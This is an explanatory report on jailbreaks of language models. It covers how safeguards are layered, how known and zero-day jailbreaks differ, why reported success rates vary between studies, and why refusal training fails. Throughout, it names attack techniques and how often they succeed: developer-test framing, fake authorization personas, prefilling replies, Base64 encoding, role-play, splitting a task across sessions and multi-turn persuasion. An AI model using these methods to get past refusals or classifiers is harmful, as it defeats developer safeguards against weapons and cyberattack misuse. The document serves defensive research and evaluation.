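# Known and new jailbreaks of language models, and whether continuous red-teaming can stay ahead of them

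## What is a jailbreak, and when is one known or a zero-day?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model to get help that its safeguards are meant to block. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user types a request, and the model writes a reply or, when it works as an agent, runs programs and searches the web for the user. Developers want their models to answer almost every request but to refuse a few kinds, such as requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Safeguards are all the measures a developer uses to prevent such misuse. An attacker using a jailbreak doesn't need a stolen password, because they type into the same text box as any other customer and change only the wording.

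Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in that the attacker is an outsider, not the user. The outsider plants instructions in a web page or a file, and a model that reads them acts against its user's wishes.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, put the definition into symbols. Let H be a harmful request that the model M would refuse if a user made it plainly. The attacker applies a transformation T and sends the disguised prompt T(H), to which the model replies with M(T(H)). The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, human or automated, finds that the reply fulfils the original request:

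Judge(M(T(H)), H) = true

The judge compares the reply with H and ignores T(H), because the disguise may have made the request unrecognizable. So a strange prompt that gets a harmless reply is not a jailbreak, and neither is a prompt that gets a reply the developer never meant to withhold. For example, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, excludes tricks that expose the model's standing instructions because it publishes those instructions itself.

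### The layers a request passes through

A deployed model is part of a larger system that applies several defences to each request. Each defence is imperfect, and developers rely on an attacker having to beat all of them at once.

The first safeguard is refusal training. After a model has learned language from a huge body of text, the developer trains it further to decline harmful requests, using examples that include attempted jailbreaks. The model learns a tendency to refuse rather than a list of banned topics. A jailbreak gets past this tendency by making a harmful request resemble something the model has learned to answer, such as a piece of fiction or a routine security check. Developers can strengthen the tendency with a system prompt, which is written instructions placed ahead of every conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released that September,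 reports that 94.67% of replies to plainly harmful test requests were harmless without a system prompt, and 99.53% were harmless with the one Anthropic uses on its own website.

Classifiers are separate automated systems that read the user's input, the model's output or the model's internal activity, and block what looks harmful. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers work in two stages. A small probe screens all traffic by examining the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it works, and sends anything related to cybersecurity to a second language model. The system then uses both results to decide whether to block the request. On most of Anthropic's products, a blocked request goes to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI checks replies while its model is still writing them. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), suspicious activations pause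 the text being sent to the user, and it resumes only if a further check finds it harmless.

A disguised request that gets past the model therefore also has to get past a second system with different training. OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the same prompt is less likely to defeat both. Output checks create another difficulty for attackers, because working attack code looks like attack code whatever story led up to it. The checks still miss some cases. OpenAI found that the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult test set.

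A developer can catch more harmful requests by setting a classifier to also block requests that are probably innocent, but this produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of blocked but likely harmless requests a "safety margin". The margin complicates what counts as a jailbreak, because a prompt can get past the classifier but obtain only material within the margin. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak.

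The distinction mattered in June 2026, when the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, having learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but classed it as minor. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but outsiders could repeat the comparison with other models. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker also announced a prompt-based jailbreak shortly after launch, and that Anthropic replied that same month that it was not a real one.

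Some attacks contain no single prompt that a classifier should block. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. In ten sessions, its testers split the task into parts that were each defensive or educational, and never showed the model the target or the goal. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, but only after a second, less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic does not regard the individual answers as violations, because its policy permits each one. Under the formula above, the judge would have to compare the replies with a request that Fable 5.1 never received.

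Developers counter this kind of splitting by monitoring across conversations. OpenAI runs automated systems that search for unsafe patterns not visible in any single moment, and its threat model covers users who spread a harmful project over several sessions, accounts and products. An attack must therefore look unremarkable as a whole, as well as in each message, to avoid detection.

The last layer acts on accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a range of responses to accounts that cross a risk threshold, from closer monitoring to a ban. One response, described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), is to make GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky. An attacker who needs hundreds of tries to find a working prompt may therefore lose the account first, and one who succeeds once may not be able to continue. OpenAI relies on this in biology,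 where it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps.

Developers do not always define "jailbreak" the same way. In its tests, OpenAI defines jailbreaks as prompts that circumvent refusal training, and it runs those tests with the production classifiers switched off. Anthropic's definition covers any technique that bypasses the safeguards as a whole. A prompt can therefore count as a jailbreak in OpenAI's tests but still be blocked by the classifiers in the deployed product.

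### Where "zero-day" comes from

The term "zero-day" is older than language models and originally referred to the number of days since a program's public release. Zero-day software was software stolen from the developer's computers before release. People later applied the term to the security flaws that made such thefts possible, and the number came to mean how many days the developer has had to fix the flaw. A zero-day attack uses a flaw the developer does not know about, so no patch exists.

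An n-day attack exploits a flaw that has been public for n days but can still be used. The developer may not have finished a patch, or users may not have installed one that exists. Publishing a patch can even help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

A zero-day jailbreak is one the developer does not know about when someone first uses it, so no specific defence exists. General defences still exist. For example, a classifier can detect weapon instructions in the output without recognising the trick that produced them. A known jailbreak is one whose prompt or technique was public, or had been reported to the developer, before the attack. If it still works, it is the counterpart of an n-day in software. Developers of hosted models have an advantage over most software companies in fixing known jailbreaks because they control the servers the model runs on. A repaired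 classifier protects every user at once, without anyone having to install an update.

### What is known, and who knows it

"Known" can refer to an exact prompt, the technique behind it, or the broad class of weakness it exploits. Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about a detective novel and instructs it never to name the murderer. The chatbot refuses when a visitor asks for the name outright. Another visitor asks for a short scene in which the butler, years later, tells a friend how the case ended, and the chatbot writes it with the name included. The publisher adds a filter against that prompt. Then someone asks for a page from the inspector's diary. This prompt is new, but it uses the same technique of requesting the name as part of a story.

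The diary prompt shares almost no words with the butler prompt, so a filter that matches text will let it through. But both prompts use the same technique of having an invented speaker give the forbidden answer. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, T(H) is new and T is old. A visitor who asks for a table of the characters' prison sentences is using a different technique, because the request involves no fiction and gets the answer under another description. Both techniques exploit the same class of weakness, which is that the chatbot learned to refuse a question but can still give the answer when a request doesn't resemble that question.

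Whether a jailbreak is known or a zero-day depends on whether its technique has been reported. Once the butler trick is public, the diary prompt is a known jailbreak even the first time somebody types it. The prison table is a zero-day if nobody has reported that approach, even if the underlying weakness is familiar. A developer who understands the weakness can expect more techniques that exploit it without knowing what they will be.

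Real techniques are harder to tell apart than these. Xu and colleagues sort 34 published attacks from 2023 to 2025 into seven families. Some families are defined by what the prompt does, such as steering a conversation gradually over many turns, and others by how the attacker produced it, such as having a second language model write and refine candidates. An automated search like this can be a new method and still produce a prompt that uses the invented speaker.

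OpenAI divided its testing of GPT-6 Astra in a similar way before the model's release in September 2026. Its testers reran old jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on established attacks, and searched automatically for new methods. Old cybersecurity jailbreaks and their variations produced no working exploits on the benchmark OpenAI used. The search for new methods found jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and OpenAI then added defences against them. Those jailbreaks were unknown when the search began, and OpenAI learned of them without their becoming public.

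Who knows about a jailbreak matters as much as how it works. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks includes a score for "discoverability". A technique that is already public, or nearly as easy to find as if it were, gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. At first only a few researchers knew the Amazon technique, and it was a zero-day for Anthropic until their report arrived. If they had posted it online instead, Anthropic and every attacker would have learned of it at the same time. The worst case for a developer is that a single attacker knows a technique and uses it quietly. A confidential report does not rule that out, since someone else may have found the same technique.

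OpenAI's usage shows that "known" can be ambiguous. Its test of "known jailbreaks" for GPT-6 Astra uses a fixed set of prompts written by other AI models, which OpenAI had instructed to attack earlier GPT models. These prompts are known to OpenAI but not necessarily to the public. Half of them came from an attacking model whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so the test also measures resistance to prompts that were new to Astra.

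### Where the software analogy fails

An engineer can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by finding the faulty lines, such as ones that fail to check a password or the length of an input, rewriting them, and confirming that the old attack no longer works. A language model has no line of code that says "answer if the speaker is fictional". Its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights that training adjusted together, and its readiness to speak as a fictional character is part of the same learned ability that makes it useful to novelists. Removing the weakness would remove some of that ability. Anthropic's severity scale allows for jailbreaks that exploit "a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch".

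So developers usually fix a jailbreak by training the model or a classifier on examples of the attack, which moves a statistical boundary. Anthropic responded to the Amazon report by training a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more innocent requests during everyday coding and debugging. A conventional patch can have side effects too, but developers would not normally describe its success as a percentage. Similar attacks may also still work after the fix. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested GPT-5.6 before its release in July 2026, reported several jailbreaks to OpenAI. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each of them, and said the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

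### Attack success rate and universal jailbreaks

Because the same prompt can fail on one try and work on the next, researchers measure a jailbreak's power by its attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which it gets the forbidden help. These two shares can be very different. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1% and n = 100, that is about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and attackers learn from their failures, but the calculation shows why a low success rate per attempt offers little protection when attackers can easily try many times. For this reason, OpenAI's multi-turn test of GPT-6 Astra counts the model as successful over n attempts only if it resists all of them.

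A success rate also depends on what counts as help. For the strongest jailbreak that its automated search found against GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured whether the model completed tasks on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the same attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. After further repairs it succeeded on none, though that result applies only to this attack. Xu and colleagues add that two attacks with the same success rate may exploit different weaknesses and so need different defences, and that a high rate in one experiment may not recur in the next.

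A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. OpenAI stresses that the attacker need not redesign it for each request, which makes it especially valuable because one discovery can unblock every step of an attack. Anthropic contrasts it with a narrow jailbreak, which unblocks one specific harmful behaviour. Neither company sets a fixed percentage of requests that a technique must work on to count as universal. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI first asked its outside testers for forbidden output on "multiple examples", then ran the candidates on longer benchmarks. In a statement after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic described a universal jailbreak as a method that can "very broadly bypass the model's safeguards", and reported that no tester had yet found one. A technique that worked on five kinds of request out of fifty might pass OpenAI's first screen but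 not meet Anthropic's description.

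## Do published jailbreaks still work on new models?

Some published jailbreaks still work on new models, but their success depends heavily on who developed the model. In 2026, testers broke one new model with an unchanged prompt written for its predecessor. They broke two others by automatically recombining techniques from papers and public forums, but the same recombined attacks failed against the best-defended models of the time.

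### An old prompt on a new model

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so anyone can download and run it. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), published in May 2026, reports a test of the model for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. The researchers used DeepSeek's own API, the interface through which other programs use the model, to send it harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. V4-Pro refused every request that they made plainly.

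The testers then tried a jailbreak that had appeared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The prompt presents the conversation as a developer's test in which no restrictions apply. It worked unmodified on 100% of the requests and took the testers about 15 minutes. Two other attacks each succeeded on 99.6%. One invented a user with special authorization and took 45 minutes, and the other supplied the start of the model's own reply and took 150 minutes. No attack fell below 98% in any domain. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were detailed.

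A model that refuses every plain request but almost no disguised ones has probably learned to recognize harmful requests mainly when they are stated plainly. DeepSeek could have found the problem by rerunning a prompt that was already public. It can still block that prompt on its own servers, but it can't update the copies that other people have downloaded.

DeepSeek's models had failed this kind of test before. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from the networking company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1, and that all 50 worked.

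Safety appears to have improved since May. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) finds the August version of V4-Pro substantially safer than the April version. Adaptive jailbreaks, which the attacker adjusts to the target, still cut the August version's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the domain. External guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no power to change the findings. Because the attacks were adaptive, the scores do not show whether the old V3.2 prompt still works.

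### Public techniques in new combinations

A word-for-word copy of a public prompt is the easiest attack for a developer to block. FAR.AI's larger study, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), therefore used known techniques in new wording. It tested flagship models from four companies in June and July 2026.

The team began by collecting 67 building blocks, most of them from research papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers. Twenty-three present the harmful request itself, for example as a gap in a document that the model is asked to complete. Another 21 add support, such as a persona or a false claim of authority. A further 17 change the form of the text, for example by encoding it, and six are fixed follow-up messages. They can be combined into more than 100 million distinct attacks. The team usually rewrote a public method instead of copying the prompt,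 because they expected that developers had already blocked the popular ones. Most of the attacks were therefore new prompts that used known techniques.

The team ran 1,500 combinations. A program picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer composed the other 500. The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To avoid testing every combination on every request, the team used three rounds. They first tested each combination on eight requests in a domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tested it on 24 more, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tested it on all 72. They counted it as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72.

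Three automated judges scored each reply on whether the model had complied, whether the reply addressed the attacker's goal, and how many of the expected harmful details it contained. When checked against human labels on 600 replies, the judges counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the study probably undercounts jailbreaks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost per jailbreak found at random |
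|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

These counts include any combination that was universal in at least one domain. Against Grok 4.5, made by SpaceXAI, 77% of the expert's combinations met that criterion. The expert did better than random search mostly by exploiting the same weak points more consistently. Across the two vulnerable models, the expert and random search tended to do well in the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

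Timm and colleagues got the $58 figure by dividing their total spending on random attacks against Grok 4.5 by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. An attacker needs only one, but this average understates the cost of finding it, because many of the 63 were variations on the same idea and the attacker would have to test a candidate repeatedly to know that it was reliable. The team modeled this case separately and estimated that a first universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 would cost $102 in chemistry and $206 in cyber, with the other two vulnerable domains in between. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimates run from $307 to $581. All these estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

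Neither model had a universal jailbreak in biology under this cost model. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested, but the technical report does not support that for biology. The announcement also gives $24 for cyber alone, far below the $206 that the report's cost model estimates for a first jailbreak.

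For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the team could only estimate a minimum cost. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true share of working combinations could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The team used a bound of this kind to calculate that an attacker searching at random would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. That minimum does not apply to attackers who use other methods. The study left out all techniques that adjust a prompt in response to the target's replies, which Timm and colleagues consider more effective against well-defended models.

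According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, after addressing the cybersecurity jailbreak that had led to the US government's restrictions. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later, in the week of July 13.

The study also measured how often each company's API blocked a plain request before the model wrote anything. Fable 5's API blocked all of them. The other three companies' APIs blocked at least 80% of the biology requests, and random search found no universal jailbreak of any model in biology. Outside biology, Google's API blocked less than 3% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the model was vulnerable in all four domains. This pattern suggests that separate screening stops many recombined attacks. Other defenses can also work, since OpenAI's API blocked less than 3% of the plain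 chemistry requests and the study still found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol in that domain.

FAR.AI's July results predate GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, but the testing company Gray Swan has tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds at 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons on GPT-6.2 Astra, and at 5.7% and 6.2% on Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, at least one of 50 attempts with a 1.4% chance each would succeed about half the time. Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions, where entrants can reuse old techniques or invent new ones, so these rates measure resistance to skilled attackers using any technique, not only known jailbreaks.

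### Old attacks across generations of models

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series, using 60 harmful questions. It ordered the models by release date and the methods by publication date. Overall, success rates fell as the models got newer. The decline was clearest within a single family, where the models have more in common.

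Some smaller models resisted attacks better than larger ones because they could not follow complicated jailbreaks and gave incoherent or irrelevant replies. A low jailbreak success rate on a weak model can therefore reflect a lack of ability. Newer models are generally more capable, so their lower rates are more likely to come from better safeguards.

Some of the old methods also scored far below their originally reported results. These methods usually rephrase the question, split it up or refine it over many rounds, which can change its meaning so that the model answers a different question. A lenient judge counts that as a success, but Huang and colleagues required a complete answer to the original question. Some published jailbreaks seem to have faded partly because they never worked as well as reported.

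The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that builds standard tests, also could not reproduce some published success rates. It gives two possible reasons: the original studies set different thresholds for success, and the older models may have been easier to break. By contrast, *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a system that automatically rebuilds attacks from published papers, largely matched the original rates. Its strongest attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on up to eight of ten models. Published attacks lose effectiveness at different rates, and some still work on most of the models researchers test.

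He and Li (2026) note in *For Research Purpose Only* that many attacks built on fixed templates no longer work on frontier models, the most capable models of their time. But their new attack, which also follows a fixed template, succeeded on average 80.7% of the time against GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measures how much ability five Claude models, up to Opus 4.6, lose under 28 jailbreaks. According to the paper, most of the 28 do not get past the classifiers on Anthropic's deployed products.

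A newer model is not always harder to break. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which also covers Fable 5.1, reports results for two kinds of attack tried on all three models. These attacks succeeded in 2.72% of attempts against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest. One of them was a single persuasive message, written without feedback from the model or a search for better wording. It worked in 0.42% of attempts against Fable 5 but 7.63% against Fable 5.1, almost as often as an automated search that tried many prompts. A family of fixed text disguises almost never worked against Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.

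Timm and colleagues also found uneven progress between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, but none were for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous flagships, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had none in any domain.

Most of these tests send a single message or a fixed script, but attackers usually do better when they can hold a conversation and react to each reply. Cisco tested 15 models, all older than those in FAR.AI's leaderboard, with both single messages and longer conversations. Single messages succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, and conversations between 7.89% and 88.30%. In conversations, the success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% against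 GPT-5.4. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro and for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off rose by more than 54 percentage points. Amazon's three Nova models, however, were easier to break with a single message. A model can therefore resist every known single-message prompt and still be vulnerable to a conversation, which is also a well-known technique.

### Why success rates from different papers cannot be compared

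Published figures for GPT-5.4 differ widely. Cisco's attacks succeeded 2.74% of the time in one message and 24.68% over several. 0DIN, a company that reruns exploits validated by researchers, reports that 492 of 1,385 attempts (36%) succeeded. *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a ranking by the security company F5 Labs, places the model fourth with a score of 93.21, where higher is better. These results could all be correct, because they measure different things.

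Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual attack success rate as a formula. Suppose a study has n harmful requests and allows up to K attempts at each. Let qᵢ be request i, let yᵢₜ be the model's reply on attempt t, and let the judge J output 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Then:

ASR = (number of requests i for which J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 on at least one attempt t ≤ K) / n

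The success rate depends on the attack and the model, but also on the judge J, the number of attempts K and the choice of requests qᵢ. Two papers that differ on any of the last three can report very different rates for the same attack on the same model.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the judge affects measured success rates by running eight attacks against three older open-weight models, using 50 requests. One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases gave this attack a 96.0% success rate, the highest of the eight. A language model that also scored how specific and convincing the replies were gave it 2.7%, the lowest. They examined 50 of the replies from one target and found that 31 contained neither a refusal nor any help, because they only translated the request back into English.

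Judges that detect jailbreaks by looking for a cooperative opening have become less reliable as refusal training has changed. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, gives the example of a user who asks how to build explosives and gets a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and a safety lecture. OpenAI trains its models to give this kind of harmless but helpful reply, but a judge that checks only the opening words would count it as a jailbreak.

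The number of tries allowed can reverse the ranking of two jailbreaks. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that rewrites the request beat one that uses nested fiction by 32 percentage points, but the rewriting attack had up to 25 tries per request and the fiction attack had one. When both were limited to five, the rewriting attack fell 50 points behind. They also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the limit on tries may not explain the whole reversal. In another experiment, they sent 50 requests to Llama 2 100 times each without any jailbreak. Half of the requests got at least one answer that the stricter of two judges rated harmful.

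Papers also count attempts differently. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports the share of attempts that worked, which was 8.19% for Fable 5.1. The share of requests for which at least one attempt worked would probably be higher.

FAR.AI's baseline tests, which used no jailbreak, show that the choice of requests can change a study's results. Half the study's requests were technical questions that did not state a harmful purpose, and the other half were less technical but plainly harmful. The team put each request to Grok 4.5 ten times. The model gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 180 technical questions and to none of the 180 plainly harmful requests.

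Studies also differ in whether they test a bare model or a full product. Artificial Analysis' safety index, *Toward a safer future* (December 2026), tests closed models through their developers' own services, which may include classifiers. It tests open-weight models without classifiers, because an attacker who downloads a model can leave them out. This is realistic, but the index ends up comparing one company's whole system with another company's model alone.

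Comparisons are therefore most reliable within a single study that uses the same attacks, judge and requests throughout. The hundredfold gap in FAR.AI's leaderboard and the decline across generations in *JailMeter* both come from such comparisons. Comparing the 100% rate on DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the 1.4% on GPT-6.2 Astra gives only a rough idea of the difference.

### How much depends on the developer, and whether prompts fade before techniques

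FAR.AI's leaderboard is strong evidence that whether published jailbreaks keep working depends on the model's developer. In tests run within about two weeks of each other, the same public techniques produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two companies' models but none for Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Timm and colleagues credit this to more than a year of work on layered defenses at Anthropic and OpenAI. They add that competitors could adopt these defenses because the methods are publicly described.

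But a company's record can change within months. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 16.25, the lowest among the latest flagships, and in August it ranked Grok 4.5 last on its leaderboard. A later edition has Grok 4.7 High in third place with 93.31, ahead of Claude Opus 5. The score comes from a vendor's own index, and some of the gain may come from the model's settings. Cisco found that multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast had a success rate 45 points lower when reasoning mode was on. Still, the change is large enough to suggest that a developer with weak safeguards can catch up quickly, at least against the attacks in one index. Fable 5.1's results show that the record of a developer with strong safeguards can also get worse.

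There is less direct evidence on whether exact prompts stop working sooner than techniques do. FAR.AI's team expected that they would, so it rewrote the prompts it collected, and the rewritten versions worked hundreds of times on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team did not publish a comparison with the original wording, so its results show that old techniques still work but not how many old prompts do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows that even an exact prompt can work on a later model than the one it was written for if the developer does nothing to stop it.

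When developers try to block jailbreaks, exact prompts probably lose effectiveness before the techniques behind them. A developer can quickly collect a popular prompt and train against it, but a technique can be worded in a practically endless number of ways. Many techniques have also lost effectiveness against the strongest safeguards, as OpenAI found when it reran old cybersecurity jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra. The least technical methods may last longest. Researchers had already written about persuasion by 2024, and a single persuasive message still worked in about one of 13 attempts against Fable 5.1.

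## Why does a technique keep working after it is published?

Once a jailbreak is public, the model's developer can respond to it, but the fix often leaves the underlying weakness in place. Experiments on open-weight models strongly support two of the proposed technical causes: refusal training acts mainly on the opening of a reply, and further training can undo refusal training. The idea that jailbreaks transfer between models because developers share data and methods is mostly conjecture. Some techniques also keep working because a developer has not deployed a defense that its competitors already use.

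### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations that researchers still use. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. For example, the prompt may tell the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic opening. The model complies because this instruction looks harmless and training has penalized it for refusing harmless instructions. In ordinary text, a refusal almost never follows such an opening, so the most probable continuation is an answer to the harmful request.

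The researchers tested this by changing the opening. Out of 32 harmful requests, GPT-4 gave the forbidden help on seven (22%) with the enthusiastic opening and two (6%) with a plain greeting. Another prompt, which banned the usual vocabulary of refusals, worked on eight (25%), but on none when the researchers reversed its rules. The content of the instructions therefore mattered, not just the extra text, though these numbers are small.

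Their other explanation is mismatched generalization. A model learns to refuse from far fewer and less varied examples than it learns language from, so it can read some forms of input in which it has never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 gave forbidden help on 34% of the encoded requests. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so on only 3%, mostly because it could not read the encoding. Since the weakness appeared only once the model was capable enough, Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not by itself solve the problem, and that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model so that they can decode the messages they are meant to flag.

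*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) adds that ciphers and rare languages seem to reduce the quality of the answers an attacker gets. These attacks may therefore become more dangerous as models get more fluent in those ciphers and languages.

Both kinds of technique still worked years later. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 published jailbreak techniques on open-weight models released between September 2023 and December 2025. Role-play and prompts that suppress refusals or dictate how the reply begins were among the most effective. One role-play prompt, which Wei and colleagues had taken from a public sharing site in 2023, succeeded on every request against four of the models, including one from December 2025. It had never worked on Claude v1.3 in 2023. Base64 techniques raised the attack success rate 4.4-fold against one of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models.

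The two explanations predict fairly well which techniques will work, but the evidence that they cause the failures is less direct. Wei and colleagues had no access to the training of GPT-4 or Claude and called their confirmation indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says that why safeguards fail is not sufficiently understood.

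More recent support is limited. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) reports that models that refused more harmless requests were also more vulnerable to an attack that exploits the tension between safety and helpfulness. The correlation was 0.97, but it rests on nine data points from three models. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) combined familiar techniques against gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. One technique alone succeeded in one of seven categories of harm, and combinations in up to five. They attribute this to mismatched generalization, because training may cover each technique separately but not the combination. They also suggest a different explanation, that a complicated prompt overloads the model's reasoning about safety, and their experiment can't separate the two.

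### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offered a narrower explanation that is easier to test: refusal training may work mainly by changing how a reply begins. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat received harmful instructions, it began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock refusal phrases. The researchers then took the version without refusal training and forced its replies to begin with a refusal phrase. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%, so refusal training could achieve nearly all of its measured effect by changing only the opening.

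To find out whether it had done so, the team compared the trained and untrained models on harmful answers that another model had written. At each token, they measured how far the two models' predictions differed. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Let x be the request, h a harmful answer and h₁ its first token. Then:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

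Training can make the product tiny by reducing only the first factor. If the second factor stays high, a model that gets past h₁ will continue almost as if it had no refusal training. Qi and colleagues tested this by prefilling (supplying the start of the model's reply), a method FAR.AI's testers later used on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given 40.

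Safety training may affect only the opening of a reply because people who write example replies don't start to help and then refuse halfway through. Once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it also seldom produces the harmful beginnings that further training could correct. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that the model learns little from the later tokens of a refusal. According to the paper, an attacker can also insert harmful text partway through a reply, so protecting the opening alone would not be enough.

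The best evidence that shallow refusal training is a cause is that attacks weakened when researchers corrected it. Qi and colleagues trained the model further on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary conversations. The success rate of five-token prefilling fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of an attack that searches for text to add to the request fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one test set. Because some attacks still worked, shallow refusal training was probably not the only weakness.

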